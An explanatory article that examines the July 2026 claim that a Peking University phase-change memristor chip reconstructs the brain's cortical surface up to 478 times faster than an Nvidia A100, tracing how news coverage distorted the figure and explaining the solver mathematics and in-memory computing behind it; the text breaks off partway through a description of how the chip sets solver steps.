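# The report that a new AI chip runs 478 times faster than an Nvidia GPU

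## What was reported in July 2026, and the terms needed to judge it

In July 2026 a team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a paper on an experimental computer chip that ran one task up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a data-center processor introduced in 2020. The task was to build a three-dimensional model of the brain's folded surface. News outlets repeated the number within days, and some cautioned that the speedup holds only for a specialized kind of computation, not for AI in general.

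The 478 figure comes from the abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (Cai, Tao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which describes hardware for a neural dynamical system. Such a system is a differential equation whose rate of change is computed by a neural network, and a computer solves it step by step. The hardware was 3.82 to 36.27 times faster than earlier hardware for the same kind of system and drew 11.75 to 24.73 times less power. It was 50.38 to 478.18 times faster than the Nvidia A100, but the abstract gives no power figure for that comparison. The A100 result is based on "hardware measurements and simulations", so at least part of it came from a computer model and not from timing a working system.

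So 478 is the top of a range, and the top is about nine and a half times the bottom.

### How the number travelled

Science published the paper on Thursday 2 July. Accounts differ on the date because it was already early on 3 July in Beijing. Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits announced the chip on its WeChat account that day, according to the technology site ITHome (IT之家), in *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026). The headline means roughly "First neural-dynamics chip arrives, to aid brain–computer interfaces and other technologies".

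On 4 July the state-run newspaper Guangming Daily (光明日报, 2026) ran an article under the same headline, including an interview with Yang Yuchao, the Peking University professor who led the work. The opening paragraph gave the speedup as 50 to 478 times. Later, when relaying Yang's account of the results, the reporter gave only the 478.18 figure and referred to the A100 as an advanced foreign GPU, without naming it.

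The South China Morning Post followed that evening with *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026), which gave only the upper end of the range in the headline but both ends in the text. A few hours earlier, the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji (快科技) had dropped the "up to" from its headline, *北大研发首款神经动力学芯片 比英伟达GPU提速478倍* (2026), which described the chip as 478 times faster than an Nvidia GPU. It also gave the range in the body.

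On 10 July, *A New AI Chip Is Reportedly 478× Faster Than an NVIDIA GPU* (Elmarhar, 2026), in the Moroccan outlet La Nouvelle Tribune, added "But There's a Catch" to its headline. It said the speedup "doesn't apply to gaming, graphics, or every AI workload", because the researchers had measured it on "specific neurodynamic computing tasks". That caveat is correct and worth having in a headline, but readers also need to know how the 478× figure arose on those tasks.

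Ten days later, Peking University published its own statement in English, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). The statement includes the 478.18 figure but not the 50.38.

| Date (2026) | Where | The claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Cai and colleagues, abstract | 50.38 to 478.18 times faster, from measurements and simulations | Nvidia A100 |
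| 4 July | Kuai Keji, headline | 478 times faster | "Nvidia GPU" |
| 4 July | Chik, headline | "up to 478 times faster" | "Nvidia GPU" |
| 10 July | Elmarhar, headline | "Reportedly 478× Faster", with a catch | "an NVIDIA GPU" |
| 20 July | Peking University, title | "matching speed of human brain" | The human brain |

Some articles reported the full range. In China Science Daily on 9 July, Diao (刁, 2026), in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世*, put "up to 478.18 times" in the headline but gave both comparisons in full, each with its own baseline. TrendForce's *Chinese Researchers Developed the World’s First Phase-Change Memristor-Based Neural Dynamical System Chip* (2026), published on 22 July, also gave both comparisons with their baselines.

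### What dropped out on the way

The detail most often left out was the lower end of the range. This omission matters because the 50 appears to belong to the most accurate reconstruction and the 478 to the least accurate, rather than both being random variation between runs. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article that goes through the paper itself, gives the times behind the range. The chip took 426 milliseconds for a full reconstruction at the strictest accuracy setting and 3.8 milliseconds at a much looser one, while the GPU took between 1.8 and 21 seconds depending on the setting. Dividing 21 seconds by 426 milliseconds gives about 49, and dividing 1.8 seconds by 3.8 milliseconds gives about 474, which match the two ends of the abstract's range, allowing for rounding.

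Chik's sentence on the result put "less than half a second" next to "50 to 478 times faster", so a reader could easily pair the half second with the 478. Live in the Future's *A Chip Smaller Than a Grain of Rice Reconstructs the Brain* did so, multiplying the two and concluding that the A100 needs about four minutes. It then derived a million-fold difference in energy, using a guess at the chip's power draw. On Maier's figures the GPU needed at most 21 seconds, so four minutes is about eleven times too long, apart from any error in the guessed power draw.

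Fewer reports included the word "simulations" than included the lower end. The word is missing from the articles by Chik, Elmarhar, Diao, Guangming Daily and TrendForce, and from the university's English statement. Diao introduced the figures as experimental results, and Kuai Keji called them measured data. The number could still be correct. Chip designers routinely use simulations, often because the rest of the system does not exist yet. But a reader who sees "measured" will assume that somebody ran the whole task on the chip and timed it, and the abstract does not support that.

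The power saving of 11.75 to 24.73 times is relative to earlier specialized hardware, as Peking University and TrendForce both report. Elmarhar shifted the comparison to GPUs, claiming that the chip also draws "significantly less power" than systems built on them. This may well be true, since a data-center GPU draws hundreds of watts and the chip's computing arrays cover 0.28 square millimeters, but Cai and colleagues do not include this result in their abstract, and the claim has no figure attached. Neuroscience News' *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed*, a reprint of the university's statement with material from the site's own staff, also shifted the power comparison to GPUs in its added questions and answers.

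In its list of key facts, the same site also changed "less power" to "less energy". Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, so the energy for a job is power multiplied by time. If the abstract means power in the ordinary sense, and the 3.82-fold speedup and 11.75-fold power saving over earlier specialized hardware apply to the same runs, the energy saving would be at least 3.82 × 11.75, or about 45 times, and the site's wording would understate it.

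The university's title dropped the comparison and called the chip the first of any kind to match the speed of the brain. The abstract has no claim about matching the brain. Its nearest equivalent is a latency below 10 milliseconds, which is partly motivated by the brain's signalling times. In TrendForce's report, the chip is the first in a fairly narrow category, neural dynamical system chips made with phase-change memristors.

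Some of the confusion came from the paper's editorial summary rather than the press. Maier found a speedup of "up to 5,089×" in the summary, noted that the paper's abstract contains no such number, and advised readers not to treat it as a result.

### The team and the commentary

The paper has 17 authors. The first, Cai Lei, has since joined the faculty of the Beijing University of Chemical Technology, which described the work in *Important Research Achievements Published by Dr. Cai Lei* (2026). Yang, the corresponding author, is a professor at Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits. Song Zhitang leads the partner group at the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

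In the same issue, Science ran a commentary, *Computing in a memory with physics*, by Xin Zheng and Ilia Valov. Both work on electronic materials at the Jülich research center in Germany, and Valov also has a post at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences in Sofia. A Chinese journal later published a translation, *利用物理特性实现存内计算* (Zheng and Valov, 2026). Neither of them is an author of the paper, so their commentary is the closest to an outside specialist's assessment that appeared that July. They are enthusiastic about the approach, but they repeat the team's numbers and report no test of their own, so the commentary is not a second measurement.

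It does contain the most careful wording of the GPU comparison. Zheng and Valov write that the chip's latency was between a fiftieth and a 470th of the A100's when reconstructing the cortical surface end to end, at the error tolerance and mesh resolution that the paper reports. (The error tolerance is the largest error the solver may make in a step. The mesh is the net of small flat pieces that represents the surface.) Their sentence includes the range, the task and the settings, but doesn't mention the simulations.

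### The terms

A **GPU**, or graphics processing unit, is a processor with many arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers developed it for images, but it also suits any calculation that splits into many similar pieces, which is why most AI models now run on GPUs. The A100 is a general-purpose GPU, so the same device can train a language model or simulate the weather, depending on the software.

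An **ASIC**, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip that engineers design for one kind of computation. They leave out whatever that computation does not need and arrange the rest around it, so the chip can do little else. Maier describes the new chip as an ASIC. A chip built for one task normally outperforms a general-purpose chip such as the A100 at that task, so some of the gain over the A100 reported in the abstract would probably have come with any good dedicated design. The abstract's other comparison, with earlier ASICs, comes closer to isolating what is new about this chip, and the speedup there is 3.82 to 36.27 times. That is still a large improvement for hardware, but the headlines did not include it.

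**Latency** is the time from the start of a computation to its result. **Throughput** is the amount of work a machine completes per second. A machine can be better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose a GPU takes 2 seconds to process a batch of 100 scans, and a small chip takes a tenth of a second per scan but can hold only one at a time. The chip's latency is a twentieth of the GPU's, but it finishes only 10 scans a second while the GPU finishes 50. The chip would suit a surgeon waiting for one image, but the GPU would be better for a hospital with a backlog of ten thousand scans. The 478 figure is a ratio of latencies and doesn't measure throughput.

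Latency also depends on how much of the computation is timed. Several of the July reports feature a time of 2.12 milliseconds, which is the chip's latency for a single iteration of the calculation at the strict tolerance. A complete brain surface at that tolerance took 426 milliseconds, about 200 times as long.

**Speedup** is one time divided by another:

speedup = time on the comparison system ÷ time on the new system

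A speedup of 478 means the new system takes 1/478 as long as the comparison system. The ratio can be large because the new system is fast or because the comparison system is slow, and a reader can't tell which from the ratio alone.

The **baseline** is whatever is at the top of that fraction. It includes the device, along with its software, the accuracy setting, the number of jobs run at once and the precision of the arithmetic. The same GPU can be several times faster or slower depending on these choices. "An Nvidia A100" is therefore an incomplete description, and "an Nvidia GPU" is even less complete because Nvidia has sold many generations of GPU. None of the July reports described the software that ran on the A100 or how many reconstructions it handled at once.

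People expected a gain from a chip like this because ordinary computers spend time moving data. The processor and the memory are separate, so every number has to travel from one to the other, and the result has to travel back. Guangming Daily compared this to an office where a clerk at a central desk calculates quickly but spends most of the day walking to filing cabinets along the walls. Computer engineers call it the von Neumann bottleneck, or the memory wall. The size of the delay depends on the calculation. It hardly matters when a program fetches a number once and uses it many times, but it slows every step of a solver that keeps reading, storing and rewriting intermediate results. In-memory computing tries to avoid the delay by doing arithmetic in the memory array itself. For neural dynamical systems, Zheng and Valov attribute about a quarter of the delay to moving the neural network's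 weights (its stored parameters). Eliminating the time spent moving the weights, and changing nothing else, would make the job only about a third faster, so a speedup of 50, let alone 478, has to come mostly from other changes.

### Questions to settle before believing the figure

1. What exactly did the team time? Rebuilding the brain's surface is one stage in working with a scan, and the difficulty of that stage depends on how fine and how accurate the surface has to be.

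2. How does the chip do it? A known physical mechanism makes a large speedup easier to credit, and it also indicates for which calculations the speedup should disappear.

3. Was the comparison with the A100 fair? This turns on the accuracy settings, on the software and age of the GPU, and on how much of the chip's time the team measured and how much it simulated.

4. How much of the whole job gets faster? A patient or a surgeon waits for the entire process, including the parts that never touch the chip. The claim about the speed of the brain belongs here too, because it depends on which part of the process one times.

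5. Does the speedup carry over to other AI work, and to language models in particular? Most people who read "new AI chip" will have had these in mind.

6. What became of earlier chips for which researchers announced similar numbers?

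## The task that was timed, rebuilding the brain's folded surface

The 478-fold speedup is for cortical surface reconstruction, which turns an MRI scan of a head into a three-dimensional mesh of the cortex. The cortex is a sheet of gray matter about 2.5 millimeters thick, and most of it is hidden in folds. Its inner boundary, with the white matter below, is called the white-matter surface, and its outer boundary, with the fluid around the brain, is called the pial surface. Each half of the brain has both, so a complete reconstruction has four surfaces. Researchers use them to measure the thickness, area and volume of the cortex, for instance to study aging or Alzheimer's disease.

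### From the scan to the mesh

FreeSurfer, the software that most researchers treat as the reference, does this with a long chain of image-processing steps that takes hours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CortexODE*, replaced much of the chain with neural networks, including a neural dynamical system of the same general kind as the one on the chip. Their pipeline shows what the job involves:

1. **Scan.** The input is a three-dimensional image of about six million voxels, each a cube one millimeter on a side.
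2. **Segmentation.** A neural network labels every voxel as left white matter, right white matter or background. "White matter" here means everything inside the inner boundary, including the deep structures and the fluid-filled cavities.
3. **Starting surface.** The software computes each voxel's distance from the edge of the labeled region, repairs any holes, and draws a mesh of triangles slightly outside the white matter. In adults the mesh has roughly 120,000 to 160,000 vertices, the points where triangles meet.
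4. **Deformation.** One network pulls the vertices in to the white-matter boundary. A second network starts from a slightly inflated copy of that result and pushes it out to the pial boundary.

In scans of healthy young adults, the starting surface lay on average 0.607 mm from the reference white-matter surface, and the last stage, deformation, reduced this to 0.115 mm. Drawing the surface at the edge of the segmentation, with no deformation, gave an average distance of 0.211 mm. Deformation therefore removes nearly half of the error that this much simpler method would leave.

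Only this last stage uses a neural dynamical system (NDS). Cai and colleagues compared the chip's "end-to-end NDS latency" with the A100's, which suggests that they timed the deformation but not the segmentation. According to Diao, the chip rebuilt both the white-matter and gray-matter surfaces.

### Why the mesh has to be closed and free of crossings

If you sealed off the cortex of one hemisphere where it meets the rest of the brain, you could in principle inflate it into a ball without tearing it. Mathematicians call such a surface genus-0. A doughnut has genus 1, because stretching cannot remove its hole. In a scan, the two walls of a narrow fold can blur together, and the software may join them with a bridge that does not exist in the brain. Each bridge adds one to the genus. It also creates a false shortcut along the surface and interferes with the next step in many studies, inflating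 each person's cortex into a sphere and lining it up with a standard atlas.

Checking the genus takes only counting. For a closed mesh in one piece with V vertices, E edges and F triangles,

V − E + F = 2 − 2 × genus

A tetrahedron has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces. Its vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2, so its genus is 0. A genus-0 triangle mesh with 150,000 vertices must have 449,994 edges and 299,996 triangles.

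The deformation stage can't change this count, because it moves the vertices without changing the list of triangles. If the starting surface has genus 0, the final surface does too. Zheng and Valov credit the chip with preserving genus-0 topology, but the same algorithm would also preserve it on a GPU. Ma and colleagues found the correct count for every method they compared.

Self-intersections are harder to avoid. A mesh can have the right count and still pass through itself, for instance where two walls of a fold have moved too far toward each other. This can bias the measurements researchers want from the mesh, even when its average distance to the reference surface is small. When Ma and colleagues swapped neighboring vertices along 0.4% of the edges, 3.2% of the triangles crossed another triangle. The average distance hardly changed (0.163 mm against 0.162 mm), but the measured area of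 the cortex rose by 2.5%. In a second test, they made the solver take longer steps, which raised the share of self-intersecting triangles from 0.12% to 0.48%. The cortex measured 1.2% thicker and 1.9% larger in volume, again with no significant change in distance.

It is less clear whether biases of this size matter in practice. *V2C-Long*, a method for following one person's cortex over repeated scans, produces some self-intersections. Its developers did not find them an obstacle in their own analyses, though they plan to reduce them.

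### Vertices that follow a differential equation

In a neural dynamical system, each vertex x moves according to

dx/dt = f(x, t)

where f is a trained neural network. Given a position, f returns a velocity, and the vertex follows that velocity as it changes from place to place. In CortexODE, f takes the vertex's coordinates and small cubes of the scan around it, and it has no separate dependence on t. It is a small network, with 328,835 parameters.

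The idea comes from Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, who started from a common design called a residual network. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input:

x(n+1) = x(n) + f(x(n))

A ten-layer network makes ten corrections to any input, because its designer fixed the number in advance. Chen and colleagues considered what happens as more layers are added and each correction gets smaller. In the limit, the corrections form a smooth path, and the formula becomes the differential equation above. A separate program, the solver, then determines where along the path to evaluate f and how often, so the number of updates is no longer part of the network's design. On handwritten digits, their version misread 0.42% of the images, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

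For surfaces, the smooth path has a further advantage. Suppose the velocity can't change too abruptly from place to place, so that for some constant L

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

for any two points x and y. Then only one path runs through each point at any moment. Two points that start apart can never meet, and a surface that doesn't cross itself at the start will not do so later. Ma and colleagues proved that their network satisfies this condition.

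The guarantee holds for exact paths, but a computer only approximates them. With the simplest solver, a step of length h is guaranteed to keep points apart only if h × L is below 1. Ma and colleagues calculated values of L between about 94 and 110, so they would have needed about a hundred steps or more to meet this condition, but they normally used 20. Some crossings remained even at 200 steps, because only the vertices follow the equation, while the triangles between them stay flat.

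### How a solver chooses its steps

Ma and colleagues used steps of equal length. The chip's algorithm uses adaptive steps, lengthening or shortening each one to keep its estimated error under a tolerance. Adaptive solvers usually estimate the error by computing the same step with two formulas, one more accurate than the other, and taking the difference between the results as the error.

A simple example of how it works is solving dx/dt = −x from x = 1, with a tolerance of 0.02 and a first attempt at h = 1.

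Euler's formula, the less accurate of the two, uses only the slope at the start of the step. That slope is −1, so x goes from 1 to 0. Heun's formula also computes the slope at the point Euler reached, which is 0, and uses the average of the two slopes, −0.5, so x goes from 1 to 0.5. The results differ by 0.5, which is 25 times the tolerance, so the solver rejects the step and x stays at 1.

With this pair of formulas the difference grows with the square of the step length, so the solver rescales the step by a square root:

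new h = 0.9 × old h × √(tolerance ÷ difference) = 0.9 × 1 × √(0.02 ÷ 0.5) = 0.18

The 0.9 is a safety margin. Now Euler gives 0.82 and Heun gives 0.8362. The difference is 0.0162, so the solver accepts the step and keeps Heun's value. The exact answer is 0.8353.

| Attempt | Start | Step h | Euler | Heun | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rejected |
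| 2 | x = 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.8362 | 0.0162 | Accepted |
| 3 | x = 0.8362 | 0.18 | 0.6857 | 0.6992 | 0.0135 | Accepted |

After the third attempt the rule proposes a step of 0.197. The curve is flattening, so the solver can afford to move faster.

The rejected attempt used an evaluation of f without changing x. Here f only flips a sign, but in a brain reconstruction each evaluation means running a neural network for every vertex in the mesh. Chen and colleagues found that their solver's running time was proportional to the number of evaluations, so they could trade accuracy for speed after training by loosening the tolerance. Maier describes the search for the right step size as the main source of delay in such systems. The new chip uses the physics of its memory cells to do this part of the calculation.

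### What a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ asks for

The chip's headline time of 2.12 milliseconds per iteration is for a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The example above takes five accepted steps to get from t = 0 to t = 1 at a tolerance of 0.02. At 10⁻⁷, the first step would have to be about 0.0004 long, and the same interval would take nearly 2,000 steps.

Better formulas greatly reduce the computation this takes. The widely used Dormand–Prince method compares a fourth-order result with a fifth-order one and needs six evaluations per step. Its error estimate shrinks with the fifth power of the step length, so tightening the tolerance from 0.02 to 10⁻⁷ multiplies the number of steps by about 11, compared with about 450 for Euler and Heun. Cai and colleagues don't name the formulas they used in the abstract.

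A brain mesh does not seem to need this much precision. The abstract gives no unit for the tolerance, but Ma and colleagues followed the common practice of rescaling coordinates so that the scan ran from −1 to 1. On that scale, one unit is about 100 mm and 10⁻⁷ is about 10 nanometers, while the image's voxels are one millimeter wide. The chip's times for one iteration and for a full surface imply that the solver takes roughly 200 steps. Even if every error pointed the same way, the total would be only 2 micrometers. When Ma and colleagues reconstructed repeated scans of the same three people, the surfaces from different scans of one brain lay about 0.2 mm apart, a hundred times as much. The comparison is rough, because errors can grow if neighboring paths spread apart, but the gap is large.

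Shorter steps may still produce cleaner meshes. With Euler's formula, increasing the number of steps to 200 reduced the share of self-intersecting triangles in Ma and colleagues' pial surfaces to 0.11% but slightly increased the distance error. With two formulas more accurate than Euler's, shorter steps improved neither measure. At the 10⁻⁷ setting, both the chip and the GPU were probably doing more work than a brain scan requires. This doesn't show that the setting was wrong for the chip, whose designers may have wanted to demonstrate precision for other uses too.

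### One step after another

A GPU can't work on several of a solver's steps at once, because step 51 starts where step 50 ended and its length depends on the error found in step 50. Adding processors doesn't remove this dependence. Within a step, the GPU is fast because the network can compute the velocity of every vertex in the mesh at the same time.

The waiting can take a lot of time, depending on the software. Chen and colleagues released a solver library called torchdiffeq. Its loop for checking the error and setting the next step runs in Python on the computer's main processor, which sends each piece of work to the GPU. *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations* (2026) says this adds a large fixed overhead to each step. That overhead dominates the run time when the equations are small and is negligible when they are large and slow to compute. A mesh with 150,000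 vertices is fairly large, so I would not assume that this overhead explains most of the A100's time.

A second drawback is that if the solver treats the mesh as one big equation, the vertex that needs the shortest steps sets the step size for all the others. Lienen and Günnemann (2022) found that sharing a step size can make a solver take up to four times as many steps, and they wrote a GPU solver, *torchode*, that tracks each equation separately. In CortexODE a vertex's velocity depends only on its own position and the scan, so in principle every vertex could use its own step size.

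Batching, or solving many problems together, keeps the GPU busier. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports an education research program that solved the equations for 25,000 learners one at a time. The GPU was less than 20% busy, and one pass through the data took about 6.2 hours, until the program advanced many learners in a single solve. Batching brain scans would also raise throughput, but it wouldn't shorten latency, and the 478 figure compares latencies.

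### What newer methods do instead

Several recent methods avoid the step-by-step solver. *SimCortex* (Moradkhani, Rushmore and Bouix, 2025) uses a network that processes the scan and produces a velocity for every point of a three-dimensional grid. The velocities stay fixed over time, so the software can use a shortcut called scaling and squaring. It divides all the velocities by, say, 256, which gives a move so small that a straight line is accurate enough. Applying this move twice in a row gives a move equal to two small steps, applying the result twice gives four, and after eight doublings the move equals 256 small steps. Each doubling uses the same operation at every grid point, with no error check and no rejected attempts, which suits a GPU.

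*SimCortex v2* (Moradkhani and Bouix, 2026) kept this approach, applying four velocity fields in turn. Because the same fields move all four surfaces, the surfaces rarely collide. The software detected no collisions between them in 92% of 560 test cases, whereas each of the five older learning-based methods produced at least one collision in every case. *CORTET* (2026), a project on the fetal brain, also uses a network that learns a fixed velocity field.

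V2C-Flow, published in 2024, still uses neural ODEs to move its mesh, and it had a lower average error than SimCortex v2 on nine of the 14 datasets in the same test. So the chip speeds up a type of calculation that is still competitive in accuracy, but a laboratory choosing software in late 2026 could pick software that doesn't use neural ODEs.

### Measuring how good a surface is

The reports on the chip mention two accuracy measures, and for both a lower value is better. To compute the average symmetric surface distance (ASSD), software samples points on the reconstructed surface and takes the mean of each point's distance to the nearest part of the reference surface. It then does the same from the reference to the reconstruction and averages the two means. The Hausdorff distance is the largest such distance in either direction. A single stray point can determine it, so many researchers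 instead report the 90th percentile, the distance that nine points in ten do not exceed.

Suppose a reconstruction is good everywhere except that it misses the bottom of one fold, and we sample ten points on each surface. All ten points on the reconstruction lie 0.2 mm from the reference, so the mean distance in that direction is 0.2 mm. Nine points on the reference lie 0.2 mm from the reconstruction, but the one at the bottom of the fold is 2.2 mm away, so the mean in that direction is 0.4 mm. The ASSD is 0.3 mm and the Hausdorff distance is 2.2 mm. The 90th percentile is 0.2 mm in both directions, so it doesn't reveal the error. Measuring only from the reconstruction wouldn't reveal it either, because all ten of those distances are 0.2 mm.

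Moradkhani and Bouix give average scores for the 560 cases:

| Method | How it moves the mesh | ASSD | Hausdorff, 90th percentile | Self-intersecting triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCortex v2 | Fixed velocity fields | 0.253 mm | 0.586 mm | 0.044% |
| V2C-Flow | Neural ODE | 0.255 mm | 0.600 mm | 2.843% |
| CortexODE | Neural ODE | 1.124 mm | 3.663 mm | 0.217% |

CortexODE's result here is much worse than the 0.11 to 0.20 mm that Ma and colleagues reported. They trained and tested it on scans from the same collections, whereas Moradkhani and Bouix ran the released version, without retraining, mostly on collections it had not been trained on. Its scores also varied widely from case to case, so the method's accuracy can depend heavily on the data.

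The reference surfaces also have flaws. Both teams took them from established software because experts can't realistically draw these meshes by hand. Moradkhani and Bouix used FreeSurfer's surfaces without manual correction, and in their test these collided with one another in every case.

### What the team says about its meshes

Diao reports that the chip's surfaces were smooth, closed and topologically consistent, followed the complex folds, and had fewer of the self-intersections common with conventional neural networks. They also showed "advantages" in ASSD and Hausdorff distance. Peking University says the system "performed well" on both. Neuroscience News turned this into "scoring exceptionally high", although lower scores are better on both measures.

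Neither these accounts nor the abstract, Guangming Daily, or Zheng and Valov give a distance in millimeters or a percentage of self-intersecting triangles. They also don't specify the dataset, the number of brains, the size of the mesh, or the method the chip was compared with. CortexODE's scores varied so much between sets of scans that "performed well" is hard to interpret without those details. The claim may well be right, but the chip stores its network's weights in memory cells that are difficult to set exactly, so reporting measured accuracy is more important for it than for a GPU.

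The mesh quality at the loose tolerance would be the most useful number, because the 478-fold speedup appears to come from that setting. A low average symmetric surface distance (ASSD) there would be reassuring but not enough, because when Ma and colleagues tested longer steps, the distances barely changed while the self-intersections quadrupled.

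## How the chip computes inside its memory

Some of the chip's memory cells store the weights of the neural network that gives each vertex its velocity, and they multiply by those weights where they are stored. Other cells set the length of the solver's next step. Engineers had already built chips that multiply by a network's weights in memory, but using memory cells to set the step length is new. It relies on a property of the cells that designers usually try to eliminate.

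### One phase-change cell

A phase-change cell contains a tiny piece of an alloy with two solid states. In the crystalline state, its atoms form a regular lattice and current passes easily. In the amorphous state, the atoms are disordered, as in glass, and the same voltage drives much less current. According to Maier, the new chip uses GST, an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium.

Heat switches the alloy between the two states. A short, strong pulse of current, called a RESET, melts part of the alloy at roughly 600 °C and ends so abruptly that the atoms freeze before they can line up. A weaker, longer pulse, called a SET, keeps the alloy below its melting point but hot enough for crystals to grow. Both states last without power, and the voltage used to read the cell is too small to change it.

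The pulses don't have to convert the whole piece. A cell with a small amorphous region conducts better than one with a large one, so a designer can define several levels in between. Each level is a conductance, the current that flows per volt. Maier gives a range of about 5 to 45 microsiemens (µS) for the chip's cells, with a spread of less than 1 µS around each level. At 10 µS, a tenth of a volt drives a current of one microampere.

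Setting a cell to a particular level is difficult because two cells of the same design can respond differently to the same pulse, as Zheng and Valov point out, and a single cell's response changes over many pulses. The chip therefore programs its cells in a loop, reading each one after a pulse and correcting it if necessary.

Network weights can be negative, but conductances can't. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), a paper on networks for spacecraft, describes a common solution in which each weight gets two cells, one for positive values and one for negative values, and the unused cell stays at zero. Maier writes that each pair on the new chip offers eight positive and eight negative levels, from 10 to 45 µS in size. That makes 16 possible weights. If the levels are evenly spaced, neighbors of the same sign are 5 µS apart. Maier also writes that a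 single cell has up to 16 levels, which may be a looser description of the same count.

### Multiplying a matrix by a vector

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights. An array of memory cells can do this using two laws of circuit physics. The cells sit where row wires cross column wires, and the voltage on each row represents one input. The current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law), and the currents that enter a column add up (Kirchhoff's law).

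Here is an array with two rows and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS | 20 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 30 µS | 40 µS |

The currents at the bottom of the columns, in microamperes, are

column 1: 10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.2 = 7

column 2: 20 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.2 = 10

A conventional processor would fetch four weights, then do four multiplications and two additions. The array keeps the weights in place and does all six operations at once. Maier says the chip's weight matrices are 32 × 32, 64 × 64 or 128 × 128, and the largest requires 16,384 multiplications.

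To make the 20 µS weight negative, the designer gives column 2 a partner column for negative weights and moves the 20 µS weight there. The positive column now collects 40 × 0.2 = 8 microamperes, and the negative column collects 20 × 0.1 = 2 microamperes. Subtracting the negative column's current from the positive column's gives 6 microamperes, the correct answer for weights of −20 and 40.

The result is still a current, so an analog-to-digital converter turns it into a number for the digital circuits. The chip uses a successive-approximation converter, which finds the number one bit at a time by comparing the current with a series of test values. Suppose a four-bit converter covers 0 to 16 microamperes and receives 10. It first compares the current with 8, and 10 is higher, so the first bit is 1. It then tries 12 (too high, so 0), 10 (reached, so 1) and 11 (too high, so 0). The output is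 1010, which is binary for ten. A current of 10.4 would give the same output, so the converter also rounds.

Digital circuits can then apply the network's nonlinear function and prepare the inputs for the next layer. Neither Maier nor Diao gives the number of bits in the chip's converters. This limits what readers can infer about the chip's accuracy, because a converter can discard detail that the cells preserved.

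It is also unclear how the brain scan enters the calculation. The network in CortexODE that reads small cubes of the scan has about 20 times as many parameters as a single 128 × 128 matrix can hold. The chip may use several matrices or a smaller network, or other hardware may process the image.

### Coarse weights and a fine tolerance

Sixteen possible values amount to four bits per weight, whereas software on a GPU typically uses 16 or 32 bits. The levels are 5 µS apart, so rounding a weight to the nearest one can change it by up to 2.5 µS, or about 6% of the largest weight. Yet the chip's best-known latency is for an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

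The tolerance and the coarse weights concern different errors, so they do not contradict each other. The tolerance limits how far each solver step can stray from the exact solution of the equation on the chip. Coarse weights change the equation itself, so the chip could follow a slightly wrong velocity field very precisely. The 10⁻⁷ tolerance therefore does not measure how close the surface is to the real brain. Designers can reduce the error from coarse weights by including the rounding when they train the network, and four-bit weights often work well in other networks.

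Noise is harder to reconcile with that tolerance. Two readings of the same cell can differ slightly, so the network may return different velocities for the same vertex. An adaptive solver estimates its error from small differences between velocities, and noise adds to those differences.

A rough calculation shows that the solver could tolerate very little noise. In CortexODE's scans, the starting surface lay about 0.6 mm from its target. If a vertex covers that distance in 200 steps, it moves 3 micrometers per step. The tolerance, about 10 nanometers on the scale used earlier, is a third of a percent of one step. An eight-bit converter divides its range into 256 parts of 0.4% each, so its rounding alone could be as large as the error the solver has to detect. The team may use finer converters, average several readings, or do the sensitive arithmetic digitally, and this calculation also assumes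 the tolerance's units. Still, the 10⁻⁷ figure would be more informative if the noise in the network's output were given with it.

### Conductance drift

When part of a cell freezes in the amorphous state, its atoms are not in their most stable arrangement. They keep shifting slightly for a long time afterwards, and the cell conducts less and less. Engineers call this conductance drift. It usually follows a power law:

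G(t) = G₀ × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

G₀ is the conductance at a first reading, at time t₀ after programming, and t is the time of a later reading. The exponent ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how fast the conductance changes. It is often around 0.05 to 0.1 for a mostly amorphous cell and much closer to zero for a crystalline one.

Take a cell that reads 20 µS one second after programming, with ν = 0.05:

| Time since programming | Conductance |
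|---|---|
| 1 second | 20.0 µS |
| 10 seconds | 17.8 µS |
| 100 seconds | 15.9 µS |
| 1 hour | 13.3 µS |
| 1 day | 11.3 µS |

Each tenfold increase in time lowers the cell's remaining conductance by about 11%, so it falls quickly at first and then very slowly. If the levels were 5 µS apart, the cell's conductance would be closer to the 15 µS level than to its original 20 µS level after about 14 seconds.

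Drift is harder to correct because the exponent depends on the cell and on its level. If every cell drifted at the same rate, all the outputs would shrink by the same factor, and one correction would fix them all. Suppose the four cells in the 2-by-2 array have exponents of 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, in order of increasing conductance. After 100 seconds, the first column's current has fallen from 7 to 5.92 microamperes, a loss of 15%, and the second's from 10 to 8.88, a loss of 11%, so no single correction factor can restore both.

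This is why designers normally suppress drift. They choose materials and cell shapes that drift less, rescale the outputs as the array ages, or reprogram the cells from time to time. The new chip needs a similar measure for its network weights, which are stored in the same kind of cell. Maier mentions the programming loop, which sets the weights accurately at the start but can't stop them from drifting afterward.

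### Using drift to set the step

In the worked example earlier, the solver replaced a rejected step of 1 with one of 0.18, using a formula with a division and a square root. Cai and colleagues store the step length as the conductance of a phase-change cell and let controlled drift adjust it. In Maier's account, the cycle runs as follows:

1. SET and RESET pulses bring a cell to a conductance that represents a candidate step, Δt.
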